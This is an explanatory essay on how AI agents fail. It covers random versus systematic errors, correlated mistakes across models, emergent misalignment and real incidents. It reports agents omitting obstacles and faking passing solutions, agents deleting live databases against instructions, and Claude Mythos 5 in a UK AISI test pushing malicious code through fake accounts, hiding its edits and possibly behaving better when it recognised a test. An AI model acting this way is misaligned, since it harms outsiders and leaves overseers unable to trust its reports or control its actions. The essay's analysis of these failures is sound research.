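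In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Suppose an older agent gets stuck on 50 of 1,000 tasks and mentions the problem in 45, while a newer one gets stuck on 30 but mentions it in 20. The newer agent gets stuck less often, but it leaves its user with ten unfinished tasks that look finished, instead of five.

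OpenAI also found that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions without retraining the model. But the instructions are part of Codex's harness, so a company that builds its own agent on the same model would have to add similar instructions and test whether they work. It would have to plant obstacles in those tests, because a user who sees only the agent's final report cannot tell that it has left something out.

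## Whether AI errors are random or systematic

An agent that leaves an obstacle out of its report might mention it if the user runs the task again, or it might leave it out every time. The difference matters because taking the majority answer from several runs removes most random errors. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its yes-or-no decisions wrong. If the errors are random, the majority answer from three separate runs is wrong only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If the agent always gets the same tenth of decisions wrong, so does every other copy of the model, and the majority answer is still wrong 10% of the time.

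Systematic errors can also add up. An agent that misdirects payments at random harms many suppliers a little, but one whose errors always favour the same supplier could make that supplier rich. Many people who fear losing control of AI imagine an extreme version of this, in which a very capable system consistently pursues a goal nobody meant to give it.

### The hot mess theory

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested an idea from a 2023 essay by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. He argued that the usual fears about superintelligent AI assume it would pursue a single goal very consistently. Because people are intelligent but often undermine their own plans, he proposed that more intelligent entities tend to be less coherent, or more of a "hot mess".

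To test this, Sohl-Dickstein asked four people to list 60 AI models, living things, famous humans and organisations. Five people then ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well their behaviour fitted a single consistent set of goals. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. But this was a small survey of opinions, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have rated simple creatures as coherent because the creatures' behaviour is easy to describe.

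Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions with measurements of AI errors. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from their own average. The team defined error-incoherence as variance's share of the total error:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

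A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score near 1 means nearly all of its error comes from inconsistency.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, mostly with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being shut down. When asked the same question about being disconnected repeatedly, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time.

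In all these settings, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made less incoherent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed flat or rose with size, and that trend was noisy. In another experiment, small models of various sizes learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell much faster than variance as these models got larger, so they learned to aim for the right point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

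### A chance of success on the second try

A yes-or-no question shows what the measure means. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and suppose that the model is right with probability p. Its average score is p, so:

error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p) = p

On a single question, incoherence therefore equals the model's accuracy. A model that is right 99% of the time scores 0.99, and one that answers by flipping a coin scores 0.5. A model that is never right scores 0, even if it fails differently each time. The same formula applies to each pass-or-fail software test in the SWE-bench experiment. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic version, in which incoherence does not exactly equal accuracy, but they found similar patterns with squared error.

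Over many pass-or-fail questions, the measure of incoherence equals the chance that a second attempt succeeds after the first has failed. This may explain why larger models' errors are less incoherent on easy questions but more incoherent on hard ones. Suppose a small model answers 90 easy questions correctly 80% of the time and always misses another ten. A retry would fix 51% of its failures. If a larger model gets the first 90 right 99% of the time but still always misses the other ten, a retry would fix only 8%. On a hard question that the small model never solves and the larger one solves 30% of the time, a retry would fix none of the small model's failures and 30% of the larger model's. The larger model is more accurate in both examples.

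The rise in incoherence with longer reasoning is harder to explain by differences in accuracy. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longest, but lower accuracy on a single question would reduce incoherence. This suggests that a retry could more often fix failures that follow long reasoning.

### Arguments over what it predicts

The blog post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that readers will take "incoherence" in its everyday sense. Under the paper's definition, a model with very small variance and even smaller bias would count as highly incoherent even though it almost never errs, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. In the comments, one of the paper's researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The team also revised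 its own blog post, changing the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent".

Even interpreted more narrowly, the measure is somewhat relevant to concerns about misaligned goals. A system that competently pursued the wrong goal would often produce the same bad outcome in every run, which would show up as bias. But the same goal can also produce varied outcomes. A thief who robs a different house each night always has the goal of stealing, but a record of only the addresses would show variance. An AI that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would show neither bias nor variance until it was in use.

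A second objection is that models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty rather than reasoning length could be making their errors incoherent. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but errors in the longer half were much more incoherent. However, this could still reflect the questions rather than the models. If a short argument can support only one plausible answer to a question but long arguments can support several, longer attempts will give more varied answers whichever model makes them.

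Another of the team's experiments supports the objection. When the researchers instructed models to reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning therefore does not seem to cause inconsistency by itself. Unusually long reasoning may instead be a sign that a model is having difficulty with the task. Developers can still use it as a warning and send those cases to a person, even if they don't know why the cases go wrong.

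The third objection is that an incoherent system can still have enormous influence. Humans are inconsistent, but they have driven many species to extinction, often without meaning to. One commenter on the critical post points out that an emerging orca civilisation would be safer living next to a nematode worm than humans, even if the worm is more coherent. AI companies are also working to build agents that can pursue a task for weeks, and an agent too erratic to do that would not sell.

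A measure of how random an AI's errors are can predict what form its failures will take, but not how severe they will be. If an agent's mistakes differ each time, they are less likely to build on one another, and people have more chances to notice them. But an erratic agent can still cause a disaster. Hägele and colleagues compare failures caused by this kind of inconsistency to industrial accidents. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

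They also limit their prediction, because bias can come either from a model failing to learn its training objective or from developers choosing the wrong one. Their tasks had clear right answers, so they expected little of the second kind. Where the objective is poor, they worry that the second kind would come to dominate, since better models reduce the other sources of error.

### Different models, the same wrong answers

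Different models often make the same errors, and repeated runs of one model cannot show this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

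Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This could be because many models train on text that contains the same popular misconceptions, or because some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If each firm chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, about 20% got no interview. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of the increase comes from shared mistakes. But an applicant whom one firm's model underrates can't count on another firm's model to rank them higher.

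Shared errors greatly reduce the value of a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people often disagree about such sentences, so some of these "errors" are debatable.

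Questions with clearer answers give similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when the others shared a misconception, they usually outvoted it. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 maths problems and found 17 that every model failed, so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 95%.

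Pairing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, this happens at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose that two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of them. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce that only to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues measured about that reduction in correlation when they paired models from different families and judged each claim from the models' internal activity. The share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose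 slightly with another way of reading the activity. Choosing a more accurate model to check another's answers may help more than choosing one from a different company.

Choosing a diverse group of models can still reduce shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks tested. The gain was often small, such as about 0.2 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The largest gain was 4.3 per 100, on Humanity's Last Exam, but the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 without a majority answer on that test. The diverse groups are still useful there if a firm can pass unanswered questions to a person. As with Knight and Leveson's student programmers, using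 different makers reduces shared mistakes but does not eliminate them.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Training can also create a systematic fault that spreads far beyond the task being trained. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (gave it further training) only on examples of insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it in many models, including by training them on bad advice.

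When Betley's team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The model seems to have learned something from the apparent intention behind the code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that training on four unrelated subjects drew on the same pattern of internal activity, already present in the model before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during training reduced the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model with no harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. These results are good evidence of a common cause in the setting tested, but Domingues and colleagues describe the wider explanation as contested.

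A systematic cause like this can produce failures that look random. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning an open model from Meta on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. If every question had the same chance of a bad answer, 59% of second attempts after a bad answer would be fine, and error-incoherence would be 0.59. Somebody looking only at that score might attribute most of the problem to chance, although one training set caused all of it. However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misbehaviour is uneven across questions, so the true score would probably be lower.

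The measured rates also call for caution, because they can vary greatly with the questions, the model that grades the answers and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. Domingues and colleagues therefore tested eight open models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and dangerous advice. They left out items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data and compared most of the fine-tuned models with versions trained on the same prompts but with good answers. Those versions showed almost none of the effect, so it seems to come from the harmful answers rather than from fine-tuning in general. Models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways.

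Repairs can also hide a fault without removing it. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments in which repaired models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained a particular trigger. KataGo's weakness to ring attacks became latent in much the same way when its developers trained it against the attacks they knew.

### Errors that earn a high score

Training usually reduces random errors because they lower the model's score, but it makes an error more common if that error raises the score. Developers call it reward hacking when a model satisfies a test without doing what the test was supposed to measure.

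Suppose that a coding agent gets 1,000 tasks, and a fake solution would pass the tests on 100 of them. Early in training, the agent fails 300 tasks by accident and fakes 20. Later, it fails only 50 by accident and fakes 80. The number of bad results has fallen from 320 to 130, but the share that are fakes has risen from 6% to 62%. The developer would record only the 50 accidental failures, since all of the fakes passed. Error-incoherence would also miss the fakes, because a fake solution that passes every software test counts as having no error.

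METR's reviewers found real agents doing this when they checked apparent successes on long tasks. Readers' comments on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mention agents that "completed" a hacking challenge by marking its tasks as done, and agents that used the chess program Stockfish in a tournament meant for AI agents. These anecdotes are little evidence of how often this happens.

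The direction of an agent's reporting errors can help show whether it misrepresents its work or can't judge it accurately. An agent that merely judged its work badly would sometimes report failure when it had succeeded. If nearly all of an agent's errors make its work look better, its training has probably rewarded such errors, although an overconfident agent would show the same pattern.

Learning to game tasks can also lead a model to misbehave more broadly. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments that found this effect in models that had learned to game harmless tasks, and others that found it in the kind of training companies use for their products. A developer who leaves flawed tests in the training data may therefore get an agent that misbehaves in other ways besides cheating on those tests.

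### What mix to expect

Many failures on long, hard tasks are at least partly random. The best evidence for this is from Hägele and colleagues, though it comes from mid-2025 models. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest a smaller random share, because the model never solved about as many tasks as it solved only sometimes. If it succeeded on half its attempts at the tasks it sometimes solved, two-thirds of its failures came from tasks it never solved, and retrying after a failure would work only one time in six. It may have failed the never-solved tasks in a different way each time, but pass-or-fail scores don't show this.

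On easier work, the best models' remaining errors look mostly systematic. On *Humanity's First Exam*, for instance, GPT-6.2 Astra gained almost nothing from extra tries. This fits the finding that errors on easy questions become less incoherent as models get larger.

The systematic errors in these studies are mostly shared misconceptions, bad habits from training and tricks that earn a high score. None of them required an AI to pursue a secret long-term goal, and these studies provide little evidence about whether a more capable system would pursue one.

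Checking an agent's work can also raise the share of its remaining failures that are systematic. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 random failures and 100 systematic ones, and a second model checks its work. If the checker catches 90% of the random failures but only 10% of the systematic ones, because it shares the agent's misconceptions, 100 random and 90 systematic failures remain. Another check that catches the same percentages of those would leave 10 random and 81 systematic failures. A firm that relies on retries and AI reviewers should therefore expect most of the failures that reach its customers to be systematic, even if most of the agent's original mistakes were random.

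## AI agents in use: bug reports, run logs and incidents

Some failures get past an agent's tests and reviewers, and users report some of them. Several studies published in 2026 sort these reports by cause or symptom. Like the studies of ordinary outages, they give each category's share of the reports but not the rate of failure.

### Bugs that need a particular answer from the model

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a study of bugs that appear only when the model gives a particular kind of answer and the harness handles it badly. Chen and colleagues collected all 32,373 issues filed up to April 2026 with four open-source projects: Codex and Gemini-CLI, which are coding agents from OpenAI and Google, and LangChain and CrewAI, which are frameworks for building other agents. They removed feature requests, installation problems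 and reports with little discussion, then read the remaining 3,037 issues and found 255 bugs of this kind.

The other 92%, which included network and data-streaming problems, did not depend on the model's answer. Most of the bugs people discussed were therefore closer to the ordinary software failures in Google's machine-learning pipeline than to anything a model had learned.

Shah and colleagues got a similar result from 385 faults in 40 agent projects. The largest of their four groups, with 155 faults, covered problems with supporting infrastructure, such as incompatible software packages and poor error handling. Another 86 faults affected the agents' reasoning and control, but many of these were ordinary too, such as a wrong file path in a model's settings. Shah and colleagues recorded odd agent behaviour as the symptom in only 24 cases. Their four groups add up to 370 rather than 385,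 so the exact shares are uncertain.

Shah and colleagues took their sample from closed issues and accepted fixes, which favours faults that developers could identify and repair. An incompatible package is much easier to identify than an agent's occasional failure to follow an instruction. The study therefore probably underestimates how many faults are in learned behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also recorded how each of their 255 bugs appeared to the user:

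| Project | Bugs | Silent errors | Crashes | Other symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82 | 56 | 2 | 24 |
| Gemini-CLI | 90 | 33 | 23 | 34 |
| LangChain | 47 | 5 | 37 | 5 |
| CrewAI | 36 | 14 | 9 | 13 |
| All four | 255 | 108 | 71 | 76 |

Silent errors were the most common symptom. In one case, Codex had edited several files when the harness summarized the session record to save space. The summary left out the edits, so Codex wrote a new plan and waited for the user as if it had just started. In another, Codex reported that it had run a program, opened the browser's developer tools and checked a network request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of Codex calling them.

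The harness partly determines whether a failure is silent or loud. When a model gave a tool an argument it could not use, LangChain usually crashed. Gemini-CLI often passed the error back to the model, which might retry repeatedly without success, and CrewAI usually showed the user a raw error message. Output that is well formed but wrong gives a harness much less to detect. Of the 67 bugs in which a model ignored an instruction, 54 were silent, as were 18 of the 20 in which it made something up.

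These silent failures are also harder to get fixed. In two thirds of the 255 cases, users blamed the harness or wrote a fix for it, but developers accepted a harness fix in only 24% and attributed the problem to the model in another 15%. One user complained that Codex had overwritten changes without asking, and suggested that the harness check each file's version first. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level".

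The 108 silent errors make up 42% of the sample, but the share among all agent failures could be higher or lower. A crash that one user reports and a developer fixes the same day may attract too little discussion to be included, and errors that nobody noticed are missing altogether. Chen and colleagues also required more discussion for some projects than for others, so the projects aren't directly comparable.

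LangChain's many crashes may be partly due to older models. Its most discussed bug involved flan-t5-xl, a small model from 2022 that replied conversationally when the harness expected a fixed format. Codex and Gemini-CLI mostly run models that their makers trained to work with them. If newer models break formatting rules less often, they will cause fewer crashes, and a larger share of the remaining failures will be silent.

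### How an error message became a news story

Bug trackers rarely show how long a failure went unnoticed or who eventually noticed it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records both for a personal assistant that Wu built and runs on a single Mac. The assistant has about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarising news and notes, and sends the results to Wu's phone. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents, lasting from 13 hours to 60 days, in which the assistant was failing while every automatic check reported it healthy.

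One incident began with a nightly job that looks for common themes in about 290 notes. The job first asks a model to pick out the important points from the notes, and then asks a model to connect them. It went wrong in five steps:

1. One of the notes contained a malformed character from a web page. The program that was writing the request to the model stopped partway through, so it sent an incomplete request.
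2. The software that passes requests to the model rejected this one and returned the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". (JSON is a standard format for data.)
3. The job wrote the message to its log, but the logging code used the same output channel as the job's results. The next program therefore stored the error message as if it were a point from the notes.
4. The second model call received several of these messages, along with an instruction to find themes. The model wrote an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
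5. The assistant sent the analysis to Wu as part of a routine digest.

There was no such crisis. The logging mistake was an ordinary fault in code. A conventional program might have displayed the error messages in the digest, where Wu would probably have recognised them, but the model turned them into a readable story. Wu calls this "fail-plausible" behaviour and found three similar incidents, although in one of them ordinary code produced the false output. Wu fixed the digest by sending log messages to a separate channel, and also added several other protections.

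The assistant had 4,286 unit tests, which each check a small piece of code, and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour. Wu estimates that a person reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures, often because a digest seemed shallow or had not arrived. A mismatched data field name had caused 67 of the checks to run an empty piece of code for months and pass every time.

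Wu also looked back at 15 of the incidents. The checks already in place would have fully caught none of them, but the checks added afterwards would have stopped 13 from happening again. The first figure is weak evidence against the earlier checks, because Wu's log leaves out any problem that a check caught in time. The second suggests that the new checks were useful, though mainly against failures that Wu already knew about.

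This is a log of one system by the person who built it, and Claude helped write both the incident reports and the paper. No independent person classified the incidents. Even if they were a random sample, 15 out of 22 would be compatible with a true share between about 47% and 84%. Wu also warns that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner. In a company where nobody reads the daily digest closely, people might catch a smaller share, and many of the other failures might never be noticed. The log is therefore much better evidence of how silent failures happen than of how common they are.

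### Security flaws behind passing tests

In a controlled study, researchers can at least count every run. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, gave seven agent frameworks 150 tasks that involved writing secure code or repairing insecure code. After removing runs that crashed or timed out, they had 1,030 results. A program flagged 252 of these as code that worked but appeared insecure, and a researcher who reviewed the flagged results by hand confirmed 170.

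In one task, an agent had to repair a program that let outsiders insert their own commands into the computer's command line. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous command in place. The program passed its tests because they used only harmless inputs. Flaws like this, where the agent left out a necessary protection, made up 48% of the 170 confirmed cases. In 31% the agent introduced a new weakness, and in 21% it added a protection that an attacker could bypass. Bai and colleagues rated 22 of the cases as critical.

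Some of the frameworks had a second agent review the first agent's work, but in the confirmed cases these reviewers rarely mentioned the security flaw. All seven frameworks used the same model, so the reviewer probably tended to miss many of the same flaws as the first agent. In 26 of the tasks, at least three frameworks produced the same type of flaw, and those tasks accounted for 107 of the 170 cases. The shared model is an obvious explanation, but the frameworks also had the same instructions, and some tasks may be harder than others.

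The 170 cases are 16.5% of the runs, but that figure doesn't measure how much agent-written code is insecure, because Bai and colleagues chose tasks about security and, in later rounds, looked for kinds of failure they had seen too rarely. They also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and current models may do much better. The usual measure of success would have counted all 170 as successful repairs. A better model would make fewer of these mistakes, but the same tests would still miss the ones that remained.

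### Agents that forget when their software restarts

An agent can also fail because its developers made wrong assumptions about the computer it runs on. Companies usually run agents in containers, which are packages holding a program and the other software it needs. Hosting platforms routinely replace containers, for instance to install an update, and anything saved only in the old container is lost. This can break an agent that needs to remember a conversation for weeks or wait days for someone to approve its next action.

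*Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source agents that use LangGraph, a popular agent framework. Of the 265 that need to keep information between requests, 99 (37%) lose it when the program restarts, and 110 (42%) lose it when the platform replaces the container. Some of these agents come with a suitable database, but their developers never connected the agent's memory to it.

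A restart can also remove a safeguard. Among agents that pause for human input, 41% lose the paused task if the program restarts while they wait. Someone might come back to approve a payment and find the request gone. Other agents repeat the step they were on when they resume after an interruption. If such an agent had already sent a payment but not yet recorded it, it could pay the supplier twice.

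These conclusions come mostly from reading code, so Mastouri and colleagues tested them by running 12 of the agents and causing the restarts and other events. Of the 16 failures they had predicted, 14 happened. In the other two cases, the agent's software included protections that weren't visible in the public code. The researchers had also predicted that agents would cope in eight cases. The agents coped in seven of these, and the eighth test was inconclusive.

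Many public projects are demonstrations that few people use, and companies' private agents may be better built. The study also doesn't measure how often these agents restart, so it doesn't show how often their users lose anything. It does show that this kind of latent fault is common and easy to miss. A developer who tries an agent for an hour on a laptop may never restart it, but a hosting platform will restart it sooner or later. Unlike most learned faults, this one can be tested for in a few minutes by restarting the agent halfway through a task.

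### Deleted databases

An agent that loses its own memory usually inconveniences one user, but one with access to a company's records can do much more damage. In the best-known cases of such damage, the agent's owner publicly described what happened.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. According to Lemkin's posts, he had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate customers' development databases from their live ones.

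In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, described a similar deletion. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the company's software when it ran into a problem with a password or key. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database and its backups. Crane wrote that the deletion took nine seconds and that the newest backup he could use was three months old. Railway later recovered the data.

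The models made serious mistakes in both cases. Replit's agent ignored an instruction and gave false information about the backup, and the agent at PocketOS guessed what a destructive command would affect without checking. But neither agent could have destroyed live data without access to it. Replit's agent could write to the live database while developing the application. The agent at PocketOS used an access key it found in an unrelated file. According to Crane, he had created the key to manage web addresses, but it also gave permission to delete volumes.

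Restricting an agent's permissions is useful partly because it works whatever the reason for the model's mistake. An instruction not to delete anything works only if the agent follows it every time, whereas a read-only key protects the database even if the agent misunderstands its task or attackers trick it. However, the restriction also prevents the agent from repairing live data.

Backups limit the damage when permissions fail, as long as the agent can't delete them and somebody checks that they work. In Wu's system, backups to an external disk failed for up to 60 days because macOS blocked scheduled programs from accessing the disk. It also blocked Wu's diagnostic tools, whose empty results looked normal. If an agent had deleted the original files during that time, Wu might not have found out that the backups had failed until trying to restore the files.

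Both deletions were obvious once somebody opened the application, and they became public because the owners chose to write about them. A large company that restores its database from a backup within an hour has little reason to tell anyone, so we can't estimate from these cases how often agents delete data. The cases do show that an agent can do this kind of damage in seconds during routine work.

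### Counting incidents without knowing the exposure

Incident databases try to collect such cases systematically. One of them, the AI Incident Database, relies largely on news reports. These databases help show what can go wrong, but a rising total doesn't necessarily mean that AI is becoming less reliable. If agents do four times as many tasks this year as last year and reported incidents double, the rate of reported incidents per task has halved. If journalists have also become twice as likely to cover each incident, the actual rate has fallen to a quarter of last year's.

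The reports often leave out useful details. Wu suggests recording how long each failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. It would also help to know what permissions the agent had and whether a working backup existed, because the same mistake by the same model can take one firm a few minutes to fix but cause another to lose its records.

Companies that run the agents have better data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Much of the fault was therefore in the test setup.

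Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude might have had internet access. That search missed a group of tests, and Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, from January, until it was gathering records for METR in August. It then searched roughly 481 million records of many kinds. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

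The incident rate depends heavily on which records are counted. Three incidents in 141,000 records is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. Most of the 481 million records showed no sign of internet access, so the model may have had no opportunity to break into anything. The first rate is closer to the risk in this kind of test, though it also covers tests in which the model never had internet access. Neither rate applies to customers' ordinary use, where the tasks are different and released models have extra safeguards.

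The search also relied on a Claude model to recognise misbehaviour by other Claude models. It could have missed incidents if the reviewing model made the same errors as the others about which actions were acceptable. The search did find all four known cases again, but with so few cases, the 3/n rule implies that the reviewer could still miss more than half of incidents.

### An attack on a real software project

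The best-documented case of deliberate misconduct by an agent comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, it was testing how well several models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve protected data. The institute had intentionally given them internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

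AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake accounts to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When somebody publicly questioned the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual internet traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone outside,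 but wrote that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. A single early decision may therefore have led to several of the nine cases. The five other models took no such action in their 44 combined runs, but by the 3/n rule their true rate could still be about 7%.

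The test made the behaviour more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to finish without going outside the test. Nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet connection and the missing safeguards. But AISI notes that Mythos 5 sometimes behaved this way even when it had correct instructions and could have solved the task as intended.

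### How this differs from a clumsy error

The agent at PocketOS made a wrong guess and acted on it, whereas Mythos 5 carried out a long series of actions that served one purpose and changed its approach when somebody got in the way. This difference matters for safeguards such as human review. A reviewer has a good chance of catching a clumsy coding mistake, and the agent does nothing to prevent that. Mythos 5 tried to deceive the reviewer. If it had succeeded, the project would have had a dangerous fault that appeared to have passed human review.

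Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of an agent's bad changes. If the agent makes an honest mistake and gives up when the reviewer rejects it, the bad change has a 10% chance of getting through. If the agent instead tries again under a new name after each rejection, and each attempt has the same 10% chance, it has a 41% chance of succeeding within five attempts (1 − 0.9⁵). Reviewers may become more suspicious after the first attempt, as this one did, but the agent may also learn what they object to.

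The agent also hid what it had done. An agent can make a loud failure silent by removing the evidence, so records it can edit are not a reliable way to find out what happened. AISI caught this failure by monitoring network traffic, which did not depend on the agent's account.

A misunderstanding could still explain some of this, since an agent might see nothing wrong in deceiving people it believes are simulated. Two follow-up reports in October examined this possibility. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation at AISI and read the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in the original incident, the agent recognised that the website was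 real but treated the developers on it as part of the test.

Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. This is hard to explain as simple ignorance. Training may have rewarded the model so strongly for finishing tasks that it accepted weak excuses for whatever finishing required. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

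AISI concluded that Mythos 5 was trying to complete the task it had been given, and no agent tried to break into the institute's own systems. The evidence does not show that the model had a secret long-term goal. In that respect the attack resembles reward hacking, but it was much more dangerous than a faked test result because it targeted other people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies, although they were most pronounced in Mythos 5.

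### Why newer models behaved better

Newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI ran them through the recreated test, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the drop in attacks comes from better training or from the models' awareness of the test.

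The attack rate alone can't show whether a new model attacks less often in general or only when it recognises the test. Suppose the model recognises the test in 80% of runs and attacks in 5% of all runs. Better training might have lowered its attack rate to 5% whether or not it recognises the test. Or it might never attack when it recognises the test and attack in 25% of the runs when it doesn't, which also gives 5% overall (0.2 × 25%). In real use, where there is no test to recognise, the model would attack in 5% of comparable situations in the first case and 25% in the second.

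Researchers can compare runs in which a model mentions the test with runs in which it doesn't. This helps, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and the runs may differ in other ways. A better check would be to make the simulation more realistic and see whether the attack rate stays low as fewer models recognise it.

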